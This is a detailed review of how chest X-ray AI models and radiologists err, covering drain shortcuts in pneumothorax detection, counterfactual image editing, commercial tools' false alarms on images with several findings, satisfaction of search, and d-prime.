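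DiffEdit, another editor, uses one mask, which it creates by finding where the noise predictions for two prompts differ. For "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", these predictions often differ at the drain, so the mask includes the drain and the editor may remove it. The masks also missed parts of the pneumothorax. Their average Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 to 100, was only 18 against hand-drawn outlines. Drawing the mask by hand solves this problem, but DiffEdit leaves everything outside the mask unchanged, which can produce a visible seam at the border.

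#### Filtering out bad edits

Some edits fail even with both masks. To filter these out, Pérez-García and colleagues used BioViL-T, a model that converts radiographs and report text into lists of numbers that are similar when the image and text match. They calculated how the image's numbers changed after editing, and how the text's numbers changed from "Pneumothorax" to "No acute cardiopulmonary process". Each image's score is the cosine of the angle between these two changes, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers discarded images that scored below 0.2, which left about 630.

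This filter checks whether the image changed in roughly the right way, but not whether it looks real. The researchers note that it doesn't detect the kinds of artefacts that LANCE and DiffEdit produce, and that BioViL-T may itself be biased.

### Results and the second model

Pérez-García and colleagues trained a classifier on CANDID-PTX and tested it on real and edited images. It correctly classified 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones. None of the edited images should contain a pneumothorax, so the classifier raised a false alarm on 82% of them.

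The ordinary test set could not have revealed this. Only 16 of its 1,865 images showed a drain without a pneumothorax, so getting all 16 wrong would have lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The editing could also have caused the errors, for example by leaving some of the pneumothorax behind or adding a texture that resembles one. To check, the researchers tested a second model, trained on a different dataset, SIIM-ACR, to outline pneumothoraces as well as detect them. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the real images and 81.7% on the edited ones. If most of the edited images still contained an obvious pneumothorax, this model should have failed on them too.

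The check is good evidence that the edits mostly worked, but it doesn't prove that the drain caused all of the first model's errors. The two models differ in their training images and architecture as well as in the use of outlines, so an artefact could cause errors in one and not the other. It is also unclear whether the second model learned to outline drains as well as pneumothoraces, because the main text of *RadEdit* mentions both but the appendix mentions only pneumothoraces.

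The second model's 12-point drop is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute it to the model still relying on drains, but imperfect edits could produce the same drop. A more direct check would be to run the editor on images that show both a drain and a pneumothorax, leave both in place, and see whether the model's answers change. The Munich studies are perhaps the best support for the main result because they found the same weakness in unedited images.

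### Hospital markings and obscured lungs

Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit for two other tests, the first on COVID-19 detectors. Early in the pandemic, developers often took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. A network can then separate the two groups by the letters that mark the left or right side, or by how much of the body is in the frame.

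The researchers deliberately trained such a detector, using COVID-19-positive images from a Spanish collection and negative ones from an American hospital. It classified 99.1% of the test images correctly. They then removed the signs of the disease from the Spanish images but left the markings in place. On these 2,774 edited images, the detector's accuracy was 5.5%.

A second detector was trained on positive and negative images from the same Spanish collection, so the markings were much less useful to it. Its accuracy was 74.4% on the original test and 76.0% on the edited images. This comparison isolates the cause better than the one for drains because the main difference between the two detectors was the source of the negative images. Anyone choosing between them by their scores on the original test would have picked the worse one.

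The other test used models that outline the lungs, a step that some diagnostic programs perform before looking for disease. The researchers edited images of healthy chests to add a pacemaker, fluid throughout the lungs (edema), or a patch of lung filled with fluid or other material (consolidation). These edits did not change the true outline of the lungs, so the correct answer stayed the same. The researchers compared a model trained on about 900 mostly healthy chests with one trained on about 169,000 chests with various diseases.

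| Dice score for the lung outline | Trained on mostly healthy chests | Trained on varied chests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real images | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Edema added | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Consolidation added | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| Pacemaker added | 85.0 | 87.3 |

The model trained on healthy chests drew its lung outline around the pacemaker, as if that part of the lung were missing. This happened because few of its training images contained a pacemaker, not because it had learned a shortcut, since a pacemaker doesn't predict the shape of a lung. Training on more varied images reduced the problem but did not remove it.

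### A newer image editor

RadEdit's main practical limitation is that someone has to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) describes an editor that learns where to make changes. It runs two versions of the noise-removal process side by side, one that follows the editing instruction and one that doesn't. At every step, a small network called a gate sets how much of each version to use at each location. The editor then combines the gate's last 25 outputs into a mask and pastes the edited region into the original radiograph, so everything outside the mask stays the same.

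Two readers judged how each editor handled 240 requests to add or remove a finding, without knowing which editor had produced each image. An edit was valid if it made the requested change, changed nothing else important and left no serious artefacts. The new editor produced 224 valid edits, compared with 197 for RadEdit. Unintended changes occurred in 1.7% of the new editor's images and 7.1% of RadEdit's.

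The gate doesn't seem to account for most of the improvement. A simpler version, which had no gate during noise removal but still pasted its result into the original, produced 220 valid edits. Afaq and Raza also ran RadEdit themselves, and its results depend heavily on the masks it receives, so it would be at a disadvantage without carefully drawn ones.

In a larger set of requests, the new editor preserved the medical devices in 476 of the 480 images that had them. This is encouraging for drain experiments, but the figure covers all kinds of device, and the hardest case is removing a pneumothorax right next to its drain. All the images came from one American collection. The study shows that image editing has improved since *RadEdit*, but Afaq and Raza haven't yet used their edits to test a diagnostic model, so it doesn't show whether classifiers have improved too.

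### Do current models still rely on drains?

Many imaging models mistake chest drains for collapsed lungs. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025). A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Li and colleagues adapted eight of them to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung), first by training only a small classifier on top and then by adjusting the whole network (fine-tuning). They analyzed the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces separately, where a drain is most likely to be easier to see than the pneumothorax itself.

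With only the small classifier trained, Microsoft's MedImageInsight detected 96.7% of the small pneumothoraces with a drain and 50.0% of those without. Fine-tuning raised detection without a drain to 72.0% and barely changed detection with one. It did not improve most of the other models. After fine-tuning, RAD-DINO detected 94.4% with a drain and 37.9% without.

Sensitivity alone can't support Li and colleagues' description of the results without a drain as no better than guessing. A model that catches half the cases does better than chance if it raises false alarms on much less than half of the healthy chests. The figures are also imprecise, because the collection has only 138 small pneumothoraces without a drain. Still, the gap between patients with and without drains is too large and too consistent across models to be due to chance.

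The models also had to outline the pneumothorax, and the drain did not help them do this. All of them did it poorly, and after fine-tuning every one scored slightly worse on small pneumothoraces with a drain than on those without. This fits the idea that outlining discourages the shortcut, but every image in this part had a pneumothorax, so the models had no need to use a drain as a sign that one was present.

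#### Unreliable drain labels

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained to match radiographs with text. Five were better at detecting pneumothorax in patients with drains than in those without. The sixth was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another part of the study. One of the five was BioViL-T, which RadEdit uses to filter its edits, so the result adds to the concern about bias in that filter.

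A later study of MedCLIP, another of the five, found a much smaller gap. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the model's internal features and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

This is weak evidence that MedCLIP has stopped using the shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have analyzed patients with drains and patients without them separately. If everyone in a comparison has a drain, the drain can't help or mislead the classifier. Exposing the shortcut requires comparing untreated pneumothoraces with drains without a pneumothorax, as Rueckel and colleagues did.

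The drain labels were also poor. People had labelled drains in the images with pneumothorax, but a program had labelled them in the rest. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found that three had drains the program had missed. The program also reported drains in 46% of the patients without pneumothorax, which is implausibly high, since the figure was 13% among the bedridden patients in Munich.

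A drain detector that performs well in tests may not solve this problem. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. But it was trained and tested on NEATX, whose drain labels for this collection cover only patients with pneumothorax. Its accuracy on other patients, who matter most for finding false alarms, is unknown.

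#### Correcting the scores afterwards

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, propose a remedy that leaves the network unchanged. They trained a classifier on images in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of other patients. They created this imbalance deliberately, but the natural imbalance in the SIIM-ACR dataset is at least as large.

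The classifier's AUC was 0.995 when separating images with both a pneumothorax and a drain from images with neither. It was 0.23 when separating untreated pneumothoraces from drains alone, so in 77% of such pairs the classifier gave the higher score to the patient with only a drain.

Kina and Petersen argue that the classifier is doing what its training rewards. If three quarters of the training images with a drain show a pneumothorax, a drain alone justifies a score of 75%. If only a quarter of the images without a drain show one, the score for those images starts at 25%. Their correction converts the scores separately for images with and without drains, so that both groups start from the same baseline.

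For example, suppose a patient with only a drain gets a score of 70%, and a patient with an untreated pneumothorax gets 40%. To move both starting points to 50%, divide the odds by three for the patient with the drain and multiply them by three for the other. The scores become 44% and 67%, so the patient with the pneumothorax now ranks higher. (Kina and Petersen fit their conversion to a separate set of images instead of using this formula directly.)

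After the correction, the AUC was 0.73 in both comparisons, so the network must have learned something about pneumothorax itself. The fall from 0.995 to 0.73 shows how much of the original performance came from the drains. The test set had only 100 images. The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, so a hospital would need a reliable drain detector or a person to enter this information.

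#### A false alarm after a pacemaker operation

All of these were research models, but a 2026 case report in the journal *Emergency Radiology* describes a false alarm in a hospital. According to a summary by RT Medical, an 81-year-old man had a routine X-ray after doctors fitted a pacemaker on his left side, and AI software marked a pneumothorax at the top of his right lung. The doctors disagreed but ordered more imaging, which showed no pneumothorax.

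The doctors were sceptical because a pneumothorax caused by the operation would normally be on the left, where they had punctured the vein. That doesn't explain why the software, which had only the image, raised the alarm. The patient had no drain, and a skin fold or the edge of a rib could have produced the mark as easily as the pacemaker.

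## Commercial chest X-ray tools when several findings are present

The false alarm after the pacemaker operation involved one patient in one hospital. To measure how accurate marketed tools are on images with several findings, researchers have to run them on ordinary patients and count the errors. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested four products this way at four Danish hospitals in *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease*. Their observational study compared patients who had many findings with patients who had few, without editing any images.

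### The Danish study

Plesner and colleagues used the chest radiographs of 2,040 consecutive adults from January 2020, with a median age of 72. They tested the tools on three targets:

- Airspace disease, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung and shows up as a hazy white area, as in pneumonia (393 patients)
- Pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung (365 patients)
- Pneumothorax (78 patients)

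Two chest radiologists labelled every image independently, and a third joined when they disagreed. The radiologists could look at all of each patient's earlier and later scans, so their labels are more reliable than labels based on the radiograph alone.

Plesner and colleagues compared the tools with the reports that 72 radiologists had written in their normal work. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings* points out that these radiologists had side views, earlier images and clinical information, none of which the tools received. The study therefore compared the tools with normal practice, not with radiologists looking at the same single image.

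The tools missed about as many target findings as the radiologists but produced more false positives. According to Healio's *AI tools result in more false-positive findings on chest X-rays vs. radiologists* (2023), the tools reported airspace disease in 13.7% to 36.9% of patients without it, compared with 11.6% for the radiologists. For pneumothorax, the false-positive rates were 0.4% to 2.4% for the tools and 0.2% for the radiologists.

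The products were Annalise Enterprise CXR 2.2, SmartUrgences 1.24, ChestEye 2.6 and AI-Rad Companion 10. These versions are now at least three years old. Harrison.ai, which lists Plesner and colleagues among its evidence, now advertises a newer model, Harrison.Rad 1.5. A hospital considering a current version should treat the Danish figures as a reason to test it, not as an estimate of how it will perform.

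### False alarms by number of findings

For each target, Plesner and colleagues then grouped the patients without it by the number of other findings on their radiographs. The ranges below run from the worst tool to the best. The group sizes come from *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Target | Findings in the image | Patients without the target | Specificity | False alarms per 100 |
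| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airspace disease | 0 or 1 | 772 | 85–96% | 4–15 |
| Airspace disease | 4 or more | 421 | 27–69% | 31–73 |
| Pleural effusion | 0 or 1 | 812 | 95–100% | 0–5 |
| Pleural effusion | 4 or more | 353 | 65–92% | 8–35 |
| Pneumothorax | 0 or 1 | 814 | 99–100% | 0–1 |
| Pneumothorax | 4 or more | 600 | 96–99% | 1–4 |

False alarms for airspace disease were much more common in patients with several findings. Even the best tool raised about 130 among the 421 patients with four or more findings, while the worst tool raised about 116 among the 772 patients with at most one.

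Radiologists also seem to have found images with several findings harder. The chart of these results includes their reports, and according to its caption, specificity was lowest in the group with four or more findings.

These figures cover only false alarms, so they don't show whether a second disease makes a tool more likely to miss its target. Plesner and colleagues found that misses depended heavily on size. The tools caught 81% to 100% of larger targets, but only 33% to 61% of vague airspace disease.

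### What the tools mistook for their targets

Plesner and colleagues published three examples of false alarms, all of which the radiologists' reports got right:

- A 71-year-old man had fibrosis (scarring) in both lungs, and all four tools reported airspace disease.
- A 78-year-old man had a skin fold on the right side of the image, and all four reported a pneumothorax.
- A 72-year-old man had a long-standing rounding of the corner between the ribs and the diaphragm. The tools reported an effusion, but a CT scan showed none.

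All three appear to be the simplest of the four failures, mistaking something else for the target. Skin folds are known to look like pneumothorax, scars are white like airspace disease, and fluid rounds off the same corner of the chest. In the second case, the tool could also have used a shortcut. Doctors had just put a catheter into a large vein, which can cause a pneumothorax, so the tool may have learned to associate catheters with pneumothorax. We can't tell from the image whether it did, but the fold is enough to explain the error.

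Other studies suggest that lookalikes, many of them normal anatomy, are a common cause of false alarms. In Sheffield, Maiter and colleagues traced most of the nodule detector's false alarms to normal anatomy and 31% to a disease other than cancer, though some had more than one cause. *Clinical outcomes and actual consequence of lung nodules incidentally detected* describes 22 false nodules marked by AI. Seven were bone, and eight were blood vessels, lymph nodes or the aorta. Five were another disease, such as an effusion, and two had no clear explanation.

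#### Tuberculosis alarms in patients with other diseases

The kind of disease can matter more than the number of findings. In *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*, Sebastian, Olaru and colleagues (2024) ran three commercial tools on 517 abnormal radiographs from Heidelberg. None of the patients had tuberculosis (TB), and 79% of the images showed at least two abnormalities.

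Lunit's INSIGHT CXR flagged 24% of the images as possible TB, qXR flagged 29% and DrAID flagged 2%. The flags were concentrated in certain diseases. qXR flagged all six patients with a lung abscess and nine of the ten with silicosis, a scarring disease caused by dust. INSIGHT CXR flagged 70% of patients with bronchiectasis (widened airways). Most of the images had several findings but were not flagged as possible TB.

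A false alarm doesn't require a second disease. *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores* examined 525 people in Zambia and South Africa who had high scores from a TB tool but no confirmed TB. Radiologists reported a non-TB abnormality in 47% of them, and only 28 people had more than one.

### Did the other findings cause the false alarms?

Interference from the other findings is one of several explanations that fit the Danish results, because patients with four findings differ from patients with one in many ways.

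The more findings an image contains, the more likely it is that one of them resembles the target. Suppose each finding has a 9% chance of setting off a false alarm for airspace disease, independently of the others. With four findings, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.91⁴, or 31%. If the chance per finding is 28%, the result is 73%. Plesner and colleagues measured false-alarm rates from 31% to 73%, so resemblance alone could account for the whole range. In that case, the other findings would have caused the false alarms by resembling airspace disease, not by affecting how the tools judged the rest of the image.

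Patients too ill to stand usually have their X-ray taken in bed, from front to back. The tools' specificity was generally lower on these front-to-back images. However, only 318 of the patients without airspace disease had a front-to-back image, so at least 103 of the 421 crowded images must have been ordinary back-to-front views. One tool checks for effusions only on back-to-front views, and it too appears to have done worst on crowded images.

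The Heidelberg study is stronger evidence that bedside views aren't the whole explanation. Sebastian and colleagues excluded bedside images and any image showing a medical device. The three tools' specificity was still only 32% to 54% for lung opacity (a white area in the lung), but 96% to 99% for pneumothorax. This is close to the Danish result for crowded images, although the Heidelberg reference labels came from one radiologist's reading of the radiographs.

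Very ill patients may be unable to take a deep breath or hold still, which makes any image harder to read. If this were the main reason the tools did worse, their performance on pneumothorax should have fallen more than it did.

Some of the findings counted as false alarms may have been real. In a lung with scarring and fluid, it can be hard to tell whether there is also pneumonia. The hospital radiologists reported airspace disease in 11.6% of the patients whom the study's readers had judged free of it, so even specialists disagreed fairly often.

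An earlier X-ray can show that a white area is an old scar, but the tools had no earlier X-rays. A human reader with only one image might make the same mistake.

#### Data that would separate these explanations

| Explanation | A way to test it |
| --- | --- |
| Lookalikes | Check whether each false mark sits on another finding, and compare findings that resemble the target with findings that don't |
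| Bedside views | Count false alarms by number of findings using only back-to-front images |
| Sicker patients | Compare images of the same patient shortly before and after a single change, such as a new pacemaker |
| Doubtful labels | Use a CT scan from the same day to check patients with few findings as well as those with many |
| Missing information | Give radiologists the same single image, with no history |
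| Distraction | Add a finding that doesn't resemble the target, away from it, and see whether the score changes |

The Danish images could supply some of this. Plesner and colleagues reported specificity by number of findings and by type of view, so they could also report it by both together. The last test requires edited images, such as those RadEdit produces.

A tool can also raise many false alarms on images with no other findings. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) tested a research system in Osaka on 375 patients, 236 of whom had no lung opacity. On its more sensitive setting, the system falsely reported an opacity in 144 of these 236 patients. Only 75 of the 236 had an effusion or a pneumothorax, so at least 69 of the false alarms were on images labelled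 normal. They also analysed images with and without medical devices separately, but only 37 patients had a device, too few to detect a small effect.

### Why pneumothorax was affected so little

Few common diseases look like a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray. Fluid, scarring, collapsed lung tissue and tumours all make part of the lung look whiter, so they can resemble airspace disease or one another. A pneumothorax looks dark, and its usual lookalikes, such as skin folds and rib edges, aren't necessarily more common in patients with several other diseases.

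Error rates also depend on the chosen threshold. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* tested AI-Rad Companion, one of the four products in the Danish study, at different thresholds for consolidation, a form of airspace disease. Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest lowered sensitivity from 88% to 14% and raised specificity from 77% to 99%. A strict threshold can keep false alarms rare even if other findings raise the scores, because most scores will still fall below it.

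The pneumothorax result is also less reassuring than it looks. False alarms rose from at most 1 per 100 patients to between 1 and 4 per 100 among patients with four or more findings. Proportionally, that could be as large an increase as the one for airspace disease. It means 6 to 24 false alarms among the 600 patients in that group, in a study with only 78 real pneumothoraces.

High specificity doesn't rule out the drain shortcut either, because patients with a drain but no pneumothorax may be too few to affect it.

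### Other studies of commercial tools

Several other groups have tested commercial tools, but none of the five in the table broke down its main results by how many other findings were present.

| Study | Tool | False alarms per 100 without opacity or consolidation | False alarms per 100 without pneumothorax | Main results broken down by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sebastian and colleagues, Germany | INSIGHT CXR, qXR, DrAID | 46–68 | 1–4 | Finding and diagnosis |
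| Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Turkey and Bulgaria | hChestXR 1.0 | 18 | 2 | Finding and hospital |
| Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Turkey | hChestXR 1 | 5 | 0.2 | Finding |
| Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, Italy | INSIGHT CXR 3.1 | 7 | 1 | Finding and reader |
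| Gipson, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, Australia | Annalise CXR 1.2 | Not tested | 0.2 | Injury |

#### The same product with different results

Basar and colleagues tested version 1 of hChestXR at the manufacturer's threshold, using CT scans as the reference, and so did Damar and Yaman. Yet the false-alarm rate for consolidation was more than three times as high in the study by Basar and colleagues.

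How each study defined a false alarm probably explains part of the difference. Basar and colleagues counted a mark as false if radiologists couldn't see the abnormality on the X-ray, even if the CT scan had confirmed it. Damar and Yaman accepted any finding in the CT report, even one described only as possible. This choice can affect many cases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) compared two tools on 1,707 radiographs and judged 45% of the abnormalities on CT to be invisible on the X-ray. They left these out of the count.

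The patients also differed. Damar and Yaman excluded bedside images, while Basar and colleagues allowed them. But three quarters of Damar and Yaman's patients had at least one target finding on CT, while fewer than half of Basar and colleagues' patients had one visible on the X-ray. Images that show disease don't inevitably produce a high false-alarm rate.

Damar and Yaman also had an emergency physician read the same images without any patient history. The physician falsely reported consolidation in 10% of the patients without it, about twice the tool's rate. This supports the idea that the Danish radiologists benefited from their extra information, although it comes from only one reader, who was not a radiologist.

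#### Many targets mean many chances of a false alarm

Giuliani and colleagues tested INSIGHT CXR on 500 radiographs from a clinic in Rome. Its specificity was 83% for nodules and at least 92% for every other finding, but only 64% for all findings together. Multiplying the nine separate specificities gives 63%, so the overall figure is about what one would expect if false alarms for different findings were independent. A tool that looks for more diseases will tend to raise more false alarms per patient, even if its specificity for each disease is no lower.

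The true specificity may be lower still, because the senior radiologist who set the reference labels could see the AI's output and may have accepted some of its mistakes.

#### Missed targets

Basar and colleagues show one image in which hChestXR marked a consolidation in the right lung and missed a visible nodule in the left. As with the nodule missed beside a pacemaker in Sheffield, the other finding may not have caused the miss, since the tool missed 23% of all visible nodules. Comparing miss rates in patients with and without a consolidation would be more informative.

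Even that comparison would leave out nodules hidden behind another disease, because Basar and colleagues count a hidden abnormality as invisible. The rule is fair to the software, which can't be expected to find what the image doesn't show, but it excludes some of the patients for whom a second disease matters most. There may be few such patients. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues used a similar rule, and only 7 of the 588 nodules they judged invisible were hidden by consolidation or collapsed lung tissue.

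#### Findings that influence one another by design

Gipson and colleagues tested an earlier version of one of the Danish study's products on 1,400 injured patients in Melbourne, using CT as the reference. They explain that the software accounts for how findings tend to occur together, so detecting one can raise or lower the likelihood of another. This is reasonable, since a broken rib can puncture a lung. It also means that a rib fracture could change the pneumothorax score even if it doesn't change how the pneumothorax looks.

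In one image with several rib fractures, the software marked a small pneumothorax at the top of each lung, but the CT scan showed none. Gipson and colleagues suggest that the software mistook the edge of a partly collapsed lower lobe for a pneumothorax. The fractures could also have raised the software's pneumothorax score, but a single image can't show whether they did.

The software raised only two false alarms for pneumothorax in the study, too few to compare patients with and without rib fractures, but it missed 104 of the 171 pneumothoraces. If it relies on fractures as evidence of pneumothorax, it should miss a larger share in patients without fractures, just as classifiers that rely on drains miss more in patients without drains. Testing this would require comparing pneumothoraces of similar size, because patients with broken ribs may also have larger pneumothoraces.

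## The gorilla in the lung scan, for radiologists and for models

Radiologists also miss things when an image contains more than one finding, and researchers studied this in people long before they studied it in AI. The well-known gorilla experiment tested whether radiologists searching for nodules notice something else in the scan. This is easy to confuse with a separate question, whether something else in the scan makes radiologists worse at finding nodules.

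### Missing a gorilla and a tumour

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, and 20 of the 24 didn't see it. More than half of those 20 had looked straight at it, according to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024). All 25 people without medical training who tried the same task also missed the gorilla.

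Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible while focusing on another task. The gorilla comes from an earlier experiment in which people counted basketball passes in a video. About half of them did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

Other researchers have since put gorillas in chest radiographs, with similar results. In one online survey, 699 anaesthetists and trainees worked through five simulated patient cases, and only 34 of them (4.9%) mentioned the gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart. More may have seen it without saying so, because the survey only asked whether they had any comments on the last case.

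Radiologists never need to find a gorilla, so Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested them on a real patient's scan that showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, as well as lung cancer. Fifty radiologists marked the nodules in a series of scans that ended with this one. When then asked about signs of breast cancer, 33 of the 50 (66%) said there were none, and 15 (30%) said there were no swollen lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss the mass.

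To check that the mass was easy to see, Williams and colleagues showed the scan to 30 other radiologists with a list of possible findings to tick. Only one (3%) missed the mass, and three missed the lymph nodes. None ticked either finding for a normal scan. The list included "a breast mass", so these radiologists knew to look for one. The drop in the miss rate from 66% to 3% shows how much naming the finding helps. An open request to report everything might have helped less.

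The mass was also outside the chest wall, where a radiologist searching for lung nodules has little reason to look. Radiologists who missed it looked at it for about half a second on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who reported it, although the statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

A narrow task doesn't always have such a large effect. Hults and colleagues describe another experiment in which radiologists read abdominal scans after hearing that the patient was donating either a liver or a kidney. The radiologists found 44% of the abnormalities on average, with no significant difference between the organ being donated and the other one.

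In all these experiments, the radiologists failed to report something they weren't looking for, but this doesn't show whether the gorilla or the breast mass made them miss any nodules.

### Satisfaction of search

Other researchers have studied whether one abnormality makes radiologists miss another that they are supposed to find. This effect is called satisfaction of search, after the original explanation that readers feel satisfied after the first discovery and stop looking. It can account for up to a third of some kinds of reading error, according to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

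In the standard experiment, *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues measured how well radiologists detected real abnormalities in the same images with and without an added simulated nodule. The nodule never overlapped the original abnormality, which was identical in both versions. The researchers scored only responses about the original abnormality. Any difference in detection must therefore come from the nodule.

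Adding the nodule significantly lowered the average AUC for the original abnormalities (p = 0.025), but when the researchers pooled all the readers into one ROC curve, the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.08). In a later reanalysis of the early studies, radiologists reported 52% of the original abnormalities without the nodule and 45% with it, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds.

#### The effect changes

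That reanalysis was part of a new experiment by Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. Twenty radiologists read 64 digital chest radiographs with and without an added nodule. Half of the radiographs had some other abnormality.

The radiologists again reported fewer of these abnormalities when a nodule was present (29% compared with 35%). But they also raised fewer false alarms (7.5% compared with 11.5%), and their overall accuracy didn't change (p = 0.93). The nodule apparently made them more reluctant to report a second finding, but no worse at telling real findings from normal anatomy. The reanalysis found the same reluctance in the early studies, but also a loss of accuracy.

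A reader, human or machine, can leave a patient's disease unreported because the threshold for reporting a finding is too high or because accuracy has fallen. Lowering the threshold can address the first problem, but it doesn't restore lost accuracy. Berbaum and colleagues don't know why the effect changed, but suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may be responsible.

A study of neck injuries also found no clear effect. Walter's *Do severe injuries distract radiologists from finding minor issues* describes how researchers used software to add minor fractures to CT scans and asked 20 trainee radiologists to find them. The trainees did slightly worse when the patient also had a severe spinal injury, but the difference wasn't significant. The researchers had expected the worst injuries to be the most distracting.

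#### Rival explanations

Viewing times don't fit well with the obvious explanation, that radiologists stop searching early. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum's group recorded when radiologists found each abnormality. The radiologists spent the same total time on an image, typically about 46 seconds, whether it contained two lesions, one or none. In a different experiment, radiologists spent less time on images with several abnormalities, but Adamo and colleagues point out that these radiologists had a 30-second limit and ran out of time on more than 80% of the images.

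The timing doesn't rule out that some people stop searching early. In laboratory tasks, people who searched for less time after finding one target were more likely to miss another. But in radiology, readers looked at most of the abnormalities they missed, and either failed to recognise them or dismissed them, so searching for longer would not be enough.

Another theory is that finding one target prepares the reader to spot more of the same kind. This fits simulated baggage searches, in which people missed fewer second items when the two items were similar. They still missed some when the items were identical, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

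A third theory is that the first target uses up attention and working memory. People missed fewer second targets when researchers removed the first from the display as soon as it was found. Adamo and colleagues combine all three theories. They propose that the reader holds the first target in working memory as a template, which guides attention towards similar things and leaves less capacity for anything else. If so, readers should miss fewer second targets as the template fades. Adamo and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is largely untested.

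#### A bias in measuring the effect

Psychologists often study these errors by having people search for faint and dark letter Ts among other shapes. Many studies compared how often people found the faint T when it was the only T with how often they found it after the dark one. This comparison exaggerates the effect because people may find the faint T first when it is in an easy spot, and researchers discard those trials, which leaves the harder ones.

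Adamo and colleagues list four ways of calculating the effect from the same data, and the results range from 0.93 to 1.63 standard deviations. Berbaum's paired images avoid this bias because every image counts, whichever abnormality the reader notices first. However, they can't show whether the nodule does harm only if the reader notices it. Adamo and colleagues use the term "mere presence effect" for harm that doesn't depend on finding the added target first.

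### Gorillas and vision-language models

In *Looked but didn't see*, Raymond, Duong and colleagues (2026) tried the gorilla test on VLMs, using still images and videos, including lung CT scans. The models could spot the gorilla, but they also showed inattentional blindness, the extent of which varied with the model generation and the type of image or video. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since superseded, was better than most other flagship and open-weight models at telling whether a gorilla was present.

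Raymond and colleagues also tested two segmentation models, which outline whatever the user names. SAM 3, a general-purpose model, found the gorilla but outlined little or nothing when asked for parts of the anatomy. BiomedParse, a medical model, did better on anatomy, but when asked to outline a gorilla in videos without one, it marked a "gorilla" on 82% of the frames.

BiomedParse's result is the opposite of inattentional blindness. One possible cause is that a model trained mainly on requests for things that are in the image learns to outline something for every request. If every test video had contained a gorilla and the researchers had counted only how often the model marked one, the model could have looked very good at finding gorillas.

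#### Why hits need a false-alarm rate

Hit rate is another name for sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity. A model that always outputs "yes" has a hit rate of 100%, so the hit rate alone can't show whether a model detects anything.

A standard way of combining the two rates is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal (bell) curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If a model's rate of "yes" answers is the same with and without the object, the two terms cancel and d′ is 0.

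Suppose one model reports a gorilla in 90% of the scans with one and 82% of the scans without. Its d′ is 1.28 − 0.92, or about 0.4. Another model reports a gorilla in only 60% of the scans with one, but in just 2% of the scans without. Its d′ is 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3. The second model misses four times as many gorillas but is much better at distinguishing scans with a gorilla from scans without one.

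The difference matters most when the object is rare. If ten of 100 scans contained a gorilla, the first model would flag 83 scans, nine of them correctly, and the second would flag about eight, six of them correctly.

The same calculation helps explain the 2015 experiment with radiologists:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First invented model | 90% | 82% | 0.37 |
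| Second invented model | 60% | 2% | 2.3 |
| Radiologists, no added nodule | 34.6% | 11.5% | 0.80 |
| Radiologists, nodule added | 29.0% | 7.5% | 0.89 |

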